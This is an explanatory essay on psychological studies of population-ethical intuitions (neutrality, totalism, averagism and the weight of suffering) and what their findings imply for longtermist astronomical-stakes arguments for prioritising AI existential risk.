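# What Geoffrey Goodwin's studies of population ethics imply for longtermist arguments about AI risk

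## The astronomical-stakes argument and the premises that public opinion can test

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue that society should do far more about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many longtermists rank artificial intelligence as the largest such risk this century. Their best-known reason for focusing on existential risk is the astronomical-stakes argument, which holds that the future could contain so many good lives that even a tiny cut in this risk would be worth more than almost anything else people could do. The argument rests partly on facts about technology and partly on claims about what makes a world better or worse. Psychologists can measure the public's views on the latter,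 which may support or undercut the case for putting AI existential risk first.

Geoffrey Goodwin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is the last of four authors on two papers relevant to the astronomical-stakes argument. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people judge populations of happy and unhappy people. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how high a priority preventing it should be.

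Goodwin led neither project. Lucius Caviola, then at Harvard, conceived the 2022 study and wrote its first draft. He and David Althaus collected and analysed the data, and Goodwin helped to plan the studies, interpret them and write them up. The funders were Effective Altruism Funds, a grant-maker in a movement that includes many of longtermism's supporters, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Althaus worked. The third author, Andreas Mogensen, belonged to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has published some of the main longtermist papers. These ties are a reason to read the question wording closely, though they don't all suggest the same bias. Althaus has also co-written a paper on reducing risks of astronomical suffering, a cause that fits badly with simply wanting more people. The data and materials are public.

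Goodwin does not argue for or against prioritising AI risk in either paper, so any conclusion about it drawn from them is someone else's inference. The 2022 experiments concern abstract populations, and the 2026 surveys include advanced AI as one example of a cause of extinction, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. Caviola and colleagues come close to longtermism in their discussion. They suggest that many people, after reflection, may support a view that gives future generations much more weight, but add that it is too early to draw practical conclusions.

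### Comparing populations

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. In a world of ten people, each with a welfare of +80 on a scale from −100 (extreme suffering) to +100 (extreme happiness), total welfare is 800 and average welfare is 80. Adding an eleventh person at +40, whose life is good but less good than the others', raises the total to 840 and lowers the average to about 76.

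Totalism holds that a population is better the greater its sum of welfare, so adding an eleventh person whose life is good but below average improves the world. Averagism judges a population by its average welfare, so the same addition makes the world worse. According to the intuition of neutrality, adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. If the eleventh person has a welfare of −40 instead, the total and the average both fall, and hardly anyone would call that harmless. The asymmetry combines the last two judgments, holding that adding a miserable life is bad but adding a happy life is neutral.

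Each position has a counterintuitive implication. A totalist must prefer 801 people at +1, with lives barely worth living, to the original ten at +80, because total welfare is 801 instead of 800. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. An averagist must say that a world of ten people at −90 gets better when an eleventh arrives at −80, because the average rises. This is one reason most moral philosophers reject averagism.

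A totalist counts extinction as the loss of every good life the future would have held. Someone who accepts neutrality can still think extinction terrible for those who die in it, but doesn't count the missing happy lives as a loss. The asymmetry can even seem to make extinction desirable, since the future would contain some miserable lives and the happy ones apparently do nothing to offset them. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen replies that this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding of the kind of neutrality involved.

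### Five premises and one sum

Spelled out, the argument for putting AI risk first has five premises.

1. An extra happy life makes the world better.
2. That value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives.
3. A surviving humanity's future would hold more good than bad.
4. AI could end or permanently spoil that future, and work now can lower the chance.
5. The right way to rank options is by expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed.

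The most quoted number comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk of losing all of them by one in a million would save 10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10 expected lives, more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom's own example uses a reduction a hundred times smaller, one millionth of one percentage point, which gives 10^8 lives.

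The result of the multiplication depends mostly on the premises about value. A future of 10^16 people is worth a million times as much as a future of 10^10 people if value is proportional to the number of lives, as the argument assumes, but only 1.6 times as much if value grows with the logarithm of that number. The result depends just as much on premise 3. Suppose one future life in four is unhappy, and that it takes three happy lives to balance an unhappy one. The total value of the future is then zero, and so is the gain from saving it. The number of happy lives needed to balance one unhappy life is called the suffering weight, and Caviola and colleagues measured what people think it should be.

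So surveys can test whether people accept premises 1, 2 and 5, and the moral half of premise 3. The other half of premise 3 is a forecast of how happy future people will be. Public acceptance of the premises doesn't establish that they are true, and Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from lay intuitions.

### What the longtermist authors assume

Not every longtermist leans on all five premises, and the differences decide how much the experiments can threaten.

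In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10^42 computer operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support 10^38 simulated minds at once, so each century of delay in settling it loses about 10^38 lives. Even counting only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss exceeds 10^13 lives per second. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

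That conclusion is explicitly utilitarian, though Bostrom extends it to any view that adds up welfare without discounting for how many people there are or when they live. He then tries to make the argument without totalism. For someone who cares only about people who exist now or will come to exist anyway, extinction would take some 40 years from each of six billion lives, so preventing it would be very important but no longer the dominating concern. Bostrom restores the astronomical stakes by supposing that some people alive today might survive to enjoy a settled universe. Even then, this person would have to trade safety against speed, since older people may die before that happens.

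Bostrom states his values more openly in the 2013 paper. He assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one (premise 1) and that it makes no difference whether a person already exists or is yet to be born (premise 2). He describes both as simplifications that he could relax. He also gives a figure of 10^52 lives for a future of digital minds. Supposing that this figure has a 1 per cent chance of being right, he considers cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. These inputs multiply to 10^30 expected lives, but the paper gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion, or 10^20. The error understates his case, and the numbers are so large that it doesn't change the conclusion.

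In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) writes more about time than about the number of people. In the passage reprinted in *Ord on the precipice that faces us* (2025), he says that Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, enough for millions of generations, and that humanity could have trillions of years if it spreads into space. He also appeals to what the living owe earlier generations and to the harm a catastrophe would do to people now alive, and neither appeal requires totalism. His later mathematical work is closer to totalism. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve, so doubling the duration at the same height doubles the value.

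In *What We Owe The Future* (2022), MacAskill reduces longtermism to three claims: future people count, there could be very many of them, and people today can improve their lives. These do not include the claim that creating a happy person is good. MacAskill nevertheless arrives at a view close to totalism, except that a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds a low positive level.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the most careful argument for strong longtermism, the claim that the long-run future matters most in today's most important decisions. A later version appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The 2021 version uses three estimates of the expected number of future beings: a main estimate of 10^24, a low estimate of 10^18, and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which assumes ten billion people a century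 for a million years, with no space settlement and no digital minds.

They then compare how much good each option does per $100. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 per cent of that risk. Spending $100 on AI safety would then do as much good as saving 100 lives on the restricted estimate, or a trillion lives on the main estimate. Asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness both do less good than nets on the restricted estimate, at 0.00003 and 0.02 lives per $100. AI is the only one of their examples that still does better than nets on that estimate, and it is also the one for which they concede there is no hard quantitative evidence.

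Greaves and MacAskill treat AI extinction and AI takeover differently with respect to population ethics. They accept that the argument about extinction may depend on totalism or something like it. But a superintelligent system that seized power, or a dictator who used one to entrench a regime, might go on to fill the galaxy with people or sentient machines. Safety work would then affect how well a vast population lived, rather than whether it existed, so the argument doesn't need premise 1. It doesn't need premise 3 either, because one can improve a bad future as well as a good one. It does require that the welfare of distant beings count in full and that their numbers continue to matter. Findings about whether people want more happy lives are therefore much more relevant to AI extinction than to an AI takeover that leaves a large population.

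The authors also identify the assumptions they cannot easily give up. Their argument would fail if welfare were discounted even modestly for coming later. Their treatment of very small probabilities, which belongs to premise 5, may also be essential.

### Why a poll cannot settle the AI premise

Whether AI could end or spoil the future depends on how AI systems behave, who controls them and whether safety research works. A survey can measure how much people worry about this, but their worry is weak evidence about the danger.

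Specialists also disagree about it. Coleman and colleagues report that several experts count uncontrolled AI among the likeliest causes of extinction this century, and cite a survey of 80 extinction-risk experts whose median estimate for all causes together was 6 per cent. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records speakers who regard takeover scenarios as speculative, distant or physically constrained. Some think any probability put on AI doom is invalid. Others reason that if the danger is centuries off, later generations will be better placed to deal with it. The study traces the disagreement partly to different standards of evidence and partly to different priorities among risks, so values play a part, but the dispute is mostly about what the evidence supports. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes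 that doubts about the leading arguments for AI catastrophe weaken the case for longtermism more broadly, and make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

### Thorstad's objection to the numbers

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) grants the totalist values but disputes the size of the estimates. He points out that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row to reach Bostrom's 10^16 lives. For even a 10^−8 chance of that, the risk per century has to stay below about two in a million. Yet many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. If later centuries are anything like as dangerous, most of those lives will never exist, however much we reduce the risk in this one.

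If the risk is a constant 20 per cent a century, surviving the present century means five centuries of human life on average, counting this one. At a billion people per century, that is five billion lives, so cutting this century's risk by one in a million saves 5,000 expected lives, compared with ten billion in the earlier sum. If the risk is a constant 1 per cent, the same cut saves 100,000.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that cutting the risk from AI by one in a million costs about $100 million, which would save 25,000 lives if spent on bed nets. On that estimate, AI safety does less good than nets if the background risk is 20 per cent, and four times as much if it is 1 per cent. Moral disagreement could reverse a fourfold advantage, for example if people give moderate extra weight to suffering or believe that each additional life adds less value. The original figure of 10^10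 lives gives AI safety an advantage of 400,000 to one, which only an outright rejection of one of the value premises could reverse. How much public values matter to the argument therefore depends on whose mathematics is right.

Thorstad adds that, on the models demographers normally use, humanity could quite possibly shrink to far fewer than a billion people, which would reduce the totals further. His models cover only extinction, so they mostly don't apply to the takeover scenarios.

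The main longtermist reply is what he calls the Time of Perils hypothesis: risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If that is right, getting through the present century secures most of the long future, and the figure of 10^16 lives applies again. Even if longtermists give the hypothesis only a 1 per cent chance, the one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth about 10^8 lives, some 4,000 times what the nets would achieve. Greaves and MacAskill argue more generally that the largest future to which one gives any credence tends to determine the whole estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but it persuades only someone who will let a 1 per cent chance of an enormous future outweigh 25,000 lives that the nets would very probably save. Coleman and colleagues set out to measure how far ordinary people reason in that way.

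## Is adding happy lives good, and does the value keep growing?

A tiny chance of an enormous future counts for a lot only if creating happy people is good, and philosophers disagreed about that long before longtermism. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". John Broome later called the second half of this view the intuition of neutrality. One argument for it starts from the premise that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Someone who never exists is not worse off as a result, so creating a happy person benefits nobody.

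In *The New Moral Mathematics*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book, Kieran Setiya grants that most people who worry about climate change would accept MacAskill's stated premises. But he argues that the call for a big future civilisation needs a more contentious belief, that extra happy lives have value. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, calls this belief "the Heart". He points out that if longtermists learned that an asteroid would destroy the Earth in 200 years, they would want to stop it so that later generations could exist, rather than conclude that there were now fewer future people to worry about.

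Bramble offers two cases against the Heart. In one, a future humanity has achieved everything it could hope for and unanimously decides to have no children and let the species end. In the other, you have a wand that could create trillions of happy beings so far away that nobody will ever meet them, and you put it down without using it. Bramble sees nothing bad in either case, though both forgo trillions of happy lives. He thinks extinction is sad and that people mistake the sadness for badness. The wand case seems weaker because it invites a judgment about the person who puts the wand down. One can think the universe would be better with those beings in it and still deny that anyone has a duty to create them.

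MacAskill's most technical argument against neutrality comes from Broome, according to the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe to the Future*. Suppose a couple could stay childless, have a child who lives a decent life, or have the same child live an excellent one. If adding a child leaves the world exactly as good as before, the decent life and the excellent life are each as good as childlessness, and therefore as good as each other. But the excellent life is plainly better. Setiya replies that having the child is only "on a par" with not having one, a looser relation than being equally good, so both lives can be on a par with childlessness even though one is better than the other.

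### Adding one person

Caviola and colleagues tested neutrality by asking people to compare a world before and after one person joined it. In Study 2a, 157 Americans imagined a million people at level 0 on a scale from −100 to +100, with lives neither good nor bad. They rated the effect of a newcomer from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). A newcomer at +100 averaged 5.06, whereas neutrality implies a 4. A newcomer at −100 averaged 3.08, almost as far below 4 as the happy newcomer was above it, which is surprising because participants in other studies weighed suffering more heavily. Even a newcomer at level 0 averaged 4.23, so participants slightly liked extra people whatever their welfare, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the amount by which the happy newcomer's rating exceeded 4.

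Study 2b repeated the question with 369 new participants, asking some about adding a person to an empty world and others about adding one to a world of ten billion neutral people. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. The empty world resembles Bramble's wand example, since the newcomer has nobody to help or crowd, and participants still thought that adding a happy life was an improvement. Fewer than 2 per cent said the question made no sense or they didn't know.

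These answers count against neutrality, at least as a description of what most people think about outcomes. They don't show that people are totalists, because a newcomer at +100 raises both the total and the average. The sizes of the ratings fit neither theory well. Participants' ratings were about half as high in the full world, whereas the total rises by 100 in both worlds and the average rises by only a hundred-millionth of a point in the full one. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone ought to create the happy person. They suggest that people might consider doing so good but optional, which would be less than a longtermist needs.

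The economist Dean Spears had already found that many people value extra lives, though more of his participants disagreed. In *Making people happy or making happy people* (2017), enlarging the population in an option made participants more likely to choose it. In one of his studies, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people. Only 46 per cent thought more excellent lives were better than fewer, and 35 per cent thought the same about good lives, while 69 per cent preferred fewer bad lives to more. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so real-world worries probably lowered the first two figures.

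For a follow-up in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) described a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly three-quarters of participants thought the prospects of a happy life and of a miserable one were both morally relevant to the decision. Only 15 per cent counted the prospect of misery alone, as a strict believer in the asymmetry would. So premise 1 has fairly broad public support when the question is about one child or one newcomer, but much less when the world already holds ten billion people.

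### Adding billions

Premise 2 requires the value of happy lives to keep growing in proportion to their number. In Study 3a, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations, one ten times the size of the other, and said which they would prefer to come into existence. Everyone in both civilisations had the same welfare. Each civilisation would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets, with no overpopulation or shortage of resources. The table gives the mean answers, where 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger.

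| Inhabitants' lives | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants welcomed an increase in happy people from 1,000 to 10,000, but on average slightly opposed an increase from one billion to ten billion, which adds a million times as many people. With unhappy people, their preference for the smaller civilisation grew stronger as the numbers rose. Caviola and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric scope sensitivity, meaning that as populations grow, people care less about adding happy lives but not less about preventing unhappy ones. The median participant said the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

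Answers about neutral lives fell by 1.17 points from left to right, nearly as much as the 1.41 points for happy lives. A decline in the value of happiness can't explain the fall for neutral lives, so participants were probably resisting, in large part, the size of the civilisations itself. Several mentioned overcrowding even though the instructions had ruled it out. The gap between the happy and neutral rows also narrowed from 0.47 to 0.23, which may reflect a real decline in the value of happy lives. This comparison is rough, because the neutral row includes people who had just judged unhappy civilisations.

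Participants also cared about average welfare. Study 3b held the total fixed by offering, for example, 4,000 people at +60 or 6,000 at +40, and participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation (mean 2.28). In the happy version of Study 3c, 213 people chose between 1,000 people at +100 and a larger civilisation with a lower average. The researchers told some to follow their gut and others to think long and hard. In this study, a 7 meant definitely choosing the larger civilisation.

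| Larger civilisation | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People gave up some average welfare for greater numbers, but there was a limit. A billion people at +50 have 500,000 times the total welfare of a thousand at +100, yet participants still leaned towards the thousand. Multiplying the population at +50 by 10,000 shifted the mean response by about a quarter of a point. Some participants may have taken +50 for a mediocre life. Of the 622 people recruited for the happy and unhappy versions together, 159 failed a question about what level 0 meant, mostly because they thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded these people, but including them gave the same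 pattern.

In Study 3d, participants did not have to trade one group's welfare against another's. They chose between a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 and one that also had another 1,000 people who were happy, but less so. When the extra people were at +10, participants answering by gut reaction preferred to leave them out (mean 2.71). In the unhappy version, participants tended to prefer a world of 1,000 people at −100 and 1,000 at −90 to a world containing only the first thousand, apparently because the additional sufferers improved the average. Yet when asked about the principle in the abstract, participants said that it is bad to create such unhappy people and good to create moderately happy ones.

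Caviola and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead many people towards totalism. Telling participants to reflect moved answers in that direction, but the mean for a billion people at +50 rose only from 2.91 to 3.55, still on the averagist side of the midpoint of 4. In Study 3d, reflection raised the overall mean for happy populations from 3.33 to 3.91, just short of the midpoint, and made no statistically significant difference for unhappy ones. Caviola and colleagues also suspect that reflection may push people towards whichever quantity is harder to work out. In Study 3c, participants were shown the averages but had to multiply to get the totals, so these experiments can't show that reflection generally leads people towards totalism.

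### What a ceiling would do to the sum

Suppose the value of future lives levels off, so that no future, however large, is worth more than 10^10 lives. This ceiling is only illustrative, because the experiments measured how strongly people preferred one population to another, and we can't infer a maximum value from ratings on a 7-point scale.

With no ceiling, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth 10^10 of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. With the ceiling of 10^10 lives, it is worth 10^10 × 10^−6 = 10^4. The same cut would avert about 8,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, so counting future generations would only slightly more than double its value, to about 18,000 lives. At Greaves and MacAskill's price for the cut, the same money could save 25,000 lives if spent on bed nets. The two options would be equal with a ceiling of 17 billion lives, and AI safety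 would be about forty times better with a ceiling of a trillion. Preventing extinction would still be valuable under any of these ceilings, but whether AI safety work beat other causes would depend on how cheaply it reduces the risk.

### Long futures and wide ones

Study 3a is weaker evidence for such a ceiling than it looks, because it varied only the number of people alive at one time. If lives last a century, a civilisation of 1,000 people contains ten million lives every million years, and a civilisation of a billion contains 10^13. Participants who chose the smaller option were still choosing a vast number of lives. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives assumes a billion people at a time for a billion years, and participants slightly preferred a population of a billion to one of ten billion. Study 3a did not measure how much they valued the extra time. The instructions also did not specify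 whether other human populations existed elsewhere.

In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, including Goodwin, participants preferred a small population that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a large one that lasts a short time, such as a billion at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and the total happiness were the same in both, so a totalist would be indifferent. The researchers hypothesised that people find more meaning in their lives when they know humanity will continue for a long time.

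That strengthens the case for preventing extinction, but it doesn't establish premise 2, and it gives little support to the largest longtermist estimates, which assume that people or digital minds will fill galaxies. If people value the continuation of humanity for its own sake, a future with a thousand times as many people need not be a thousand times as good.

### Averages in a large world

Averagists might seem safe from the astronomical-stakes argument, since a larger population with the same average is no better. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this changes once averagists include everyone who exists whatever we do, such as past animals and distant aliens. Let Z be the number of these background beings and z their average welfare. Adding F future people with an average welfare of f changes the overall average by

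F(f − z) / (F + Z).

If F is much larger than Z, the change is close to f − z, and adding more people makes almost no difference. If Z is much larger than F, the change is close to F(f − z)/Z, which doubles when F doubles. The effect on the average is then tiny, but so is the effect of helping people alive today. Saving the future therefore becomes more important relative to helping them as F grows. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for variable value views, on which each extra life adds less as the whole population grows.

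In the first version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) estimated that about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They compared securing 10^17 future people at a welfare of 2 with raising ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. On averagism, securing the future is about twice as good if there is no background population. It is about 4,000 times as good with 10^13 background beings at an average welfare of 0, and 40 million times as good with 10^20, which is almost exactly what an additive theory would give.

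The direction of the effect depends on how well off the background beings are. If the universe is full of aliens who live better than our descendants would, an averagist should think human survival makes things worse. The 2020 calculations also don't address how an averagist should treat a small chance of a good outcome. It's doubtful that ordinary people's averagism works this way. Participants in Study 3c seem to have judged only the civilisations described to them, and nobody has shown that they would include prehistoric mammals in the average. The result therefore matters more to philosophers who accept averagism as a theory. It also doesn't remove the ceiling in the earlier example, because that ceiling applies only to future lives, whereas a variable value view applies the levelling-off to everyone who ever lives.

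### Whether the answers are evidence about value

The falling preference for happy lives in Study 3a is hard to explain as scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond poorly to large numbers. In a well-known experiment, participants offered about the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Few would conclude that the extra birds are worthless, and a longtermist can say the same of the extra happy lives. But if participants in Study 3a simply couldn't grasp billions, their aversion to larger unhappy populations should have weakened too, and it grew.

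The averagist answers are easier to debunk. People tend to prefer saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900 because they focus on the proportion, and this tendency weakens when they reflect. Caviola and colleagues suggest that participants may also replace a hard question about a population with an easier one about a single life containing the same mix of happiness and suffering. The easier question leaves out population size, so the answer would depend only on the average.

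The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two experts assess the 2022 paper. According to Reinstein's summary, Stijn Bruers, the first evaluator, is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality. Bruers expects people's views to depend on the options offered, so someone who prefers population A to B might change their mind once C is available. The conflict between concrete and abstract answers in Study 3d gives some support to this worry.

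The anonymous second evaluator objects to the "hedonic arithmetic" of the happiness scale, since people adapt to both good and bad circumstances. This objection applies at least as strongly to the astronomical-stakes argument, which adds up welfare across far more people. The evaluator also doubts that participants understood the totals. In Study 3b, only 47 per cent recognised that the two civilisations had equal total welfare, and about a third or fewer calculated that total correctly. The preference for the higher average remained when the researchers excluded everyone who made a mistake, so miscalculation can't be the whole explanation.

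The evaluator's complaint about averaging is harder to answer. A mean of 3.71 may not describe any participant's view, and individual answers varied widely. In Study 3d, between 17 and 40 per cent of participants gave the most extreme averagist answer, depending on the question, and between 7 and 16 per cent gave the most extreme totalist one. Changes between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact position of a mean, as the evaluator partly concedes. We can therefore be more confident that people become less keen on additional happy lives as populations grow than that they oppose going from one billion people to ten billion.

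Caviola and colleagues think that there may be no consistent theory that fits all these intuitions, and that one response is to remain uncertain which theory is right. That uncertainty could make the stakes astronomical again. Someone who gives totalism a 1 per cent chance of being true, and applies expected value to moral theories as well as outcomes, still values the one-in-a-million cut at about 10^8 lives. The 10^4 lives from a theory with a ceiling hardly affect the total. This calculation assumes that one life has the same weight in both theories, and philosophers have proposed several rival ways of making that comparison. It also makes the argument depend less on premise 2 and more on premise 5, the reliance on expected value.

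## How much more does suffering count than happiness?

For premise 3 to be true, the future would have to hold more good than bad, which depends partly on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering.

Someone who says that suffering matters more than happiness could mean several things. They might think that suffering is usually more intense, so that the worst pain is further from neutral than the best pleasure. They might think that suffering counts for more even when it is equally intense. Or they might think that no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering, such as torture. Anyone who holds this last view will probably think almost any very large future is bad, since it would likely contain some torture.

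### How many people must be happy

In Study 1a, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. Participants gave the percentage of happy people at which it would be better for this world to exist than not. The average was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants judged how much of each person's life had to be happy, and their average was 75 per cent.

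Few of the 474 participants can have thought that nothing outweighs torture, because anyone who did would have had to answer 100 per cent. The average participant accepted a world in which nearly a quarter of people felt as if they were being tortured. But we can't tell from the study whether participants gave suffering extra weight or just thought torture is more intense than falling in love.

Study 1b varied the intensity on the scale from −100 to +100. The table's last column shows the break-even share for someone who takes the scale literally and counts a mildly happy person as +1 and a mildly unhappy one as −1.

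| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Share if the scale is taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

The 356 participants adjusted their answers in the right direction, but by far too little. When mild happiness had to make up for extreme suffering, they asked for less happiness than equal weighting requires, which would mean that suffering counts for less than happiness. It's doubtful that anyone believes this. Many participants may have wanted a clear majority of people to be happy, so these percentages are a poor guide to the exact exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

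In Study 1c, the researchers tried to remove differences in intensity by telling participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. They excluded the four people who rejected this. The other 278 still wanted about 62 per cent of people to be happy, or each person to be happy about 60 per cent of the time. So on average, people seem to give suffering about 1.5 times as much weight as equally intense happiness. However, the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered either 50 or 51. Only about 20 per cent did so for mild experiences in Study 1b, which suggests that some of the earlier asymmetry came from people imagining the suffering as more intense.

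Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, argues that the asymmetry reflects how suffering feels rather than a moral judgment, because participants gave the same answers about populations as about single lives. Study 1c counts against this, because participants wanted a life to contain more happiness than suffering even after accepting that the person living it would call an equal mixture of the two neutral.

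### Pressing the button

In a pilot study, Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a new world, in which 10 people generally suffer and some larger number are generally happy. The median participant would push the button only if at least 1,000 people were happy, or 100 for each person who suffered. That is more than thirty times the ratio in Study 1a, even though "generally suffer" sounds much milder than torture. The question and result appear in the paper's supplementary materials, and Contestabile quotes them.

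One explanation is that people judge an outcome differently from an act that brings it about. Most people agree that one death is better than five, but many of them think it would be wrong to push someone off a footbridge to save five others. In Study 1a, participants judged only whether a world was worth having, whereas pressing the button would make them responsible for the misery of ten people.

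The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman had earlier asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and 13 said no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. Contestabile argues that a moral rule against harming people can't fully explain the later pilot's results, because participants were willing to push the button for a high enough number. He suggests that being responsible for the new world made them empathise more with the people in it. But a rule against harm can allow exceptions when the benefits are large enough, so his argument doesn't rule out that explanation.

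The response format may also have mattered. On a percentage scale, going from 3:1 to 100:1 means moving only from 75 to 99, whereas a blank space makes it easy to write a large round number. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that framing could explain part of the difference.

The astronomical-stakes argument is about how good an outcome is, so Studies 1a to 1c are more relevant to it than the pilot. Preventing extinction also differs from pushing the button, because it lets an existing population continue. Deciding to settle other planets would be more like pushing the button.

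### Is the asymmetry only a matter of wording?

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, thinks the researchers missed a possible explanation for their results. According to Reinstein, Bruers objects that they asked only when a world becomes "overall positive". Suppose someone weighs happiness and suffering equally but calls a world positive only when happiness clearly outweighs suffering. This person might say that 75 per cent of people must be happy for a world to be positive, and also that 75 per cent must be unhappy for it to be negative. Someone who counts suffering three times as heavily would also require 75 per cent to be happy for a positive world, but only 25 per cent to be unhappy for a negative one.

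Asking both questions would therefore distinguish the two views. Reinstein searched for follow-up research on the paper and found none. The original wording gives Bruers's imagined participant less room, because it defines a positive world as one that is better to have than not. But people may still have wanted a comfortable margin before calling a world positive.

If Bruers is right, the results no longer conflict with Studies 2a and 2b, in which participants thought adding an unhappy person was about as bad as adding a happy person was good. Caviola and colleagues suggest instead that people judge a change to a population differently from its final state. People may well do this, but the astronomical-stakes argument adds up the value of individual lives. If each happy life adds as much value as each unhappy life removes, a world in which 51 per cent of people are happy must be good. The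 argument requires a single suffering weight, and the experiments support weights from 1 to about 3, or 100 if one includes the button.

### What the weight does to the stakes

Suppose that a share p of future lives is happy and the rest are unhappy. If a happy life counts as 1 and an unhappy life as −w, where w is the suffering weight, the average value of a life is

p − w(1 − p).

This is positive when p is greater than w/(1 + w). The table gives this break-even share for four weights, along with the average value of a life in two possible futures. The weights of 1.6, 3.1 and 100 correspond to Study 1c, Study 1a and the button pilot.

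| Suffering weight | Break-even share of happy lives | Value per life if 90% are happy | Value per life if 80% are happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1.6 | 62% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 3.1 | 76% | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 99% | −9.1 | −19.2 |

If 90 per cent of future lives are happy, raising the weight on suffering from 1 to 3.1 reduces the value of the future by about a quarter. Bostrom's gain of 10 billion lives from a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk becomes about 8 billion with equal weights and 6 billion with a weight of 3.1. The difference is small in an argument whose estimates differ by factors of thousands. This future would be bad overall only if the weight exceeded 9. With a weight of 100, the same cut in risk would do as much harm as the loss of 91 billion happy lives.

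Moderate weights on suffering matter more if the future is less happy. If 80 per cent of lives are happy, a weight of 3.1 removes 70 per cent of the value that equal weighting would give. So for anyone who uses a moderate weight, the value of the future depends heavily on the forecast share of happy lives.

### How good is life now?

A forecast could start from the present. Contestabile applied weights from these studies to the Gallup World Poll, in which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). The average answer between 2005 and 2011 was 5.3. Contestabile treats 5 as neutral and measures how far each answer is above or below it. With equal weights, happiness makes up 60 per cent of the total. If suffering is given more weight, rising from 1.5 for people who answer 4 to 3 for people who answer 0, it makes up 59 per cent. A uniform weight of 1.5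 on suffering would make the two almost equal.

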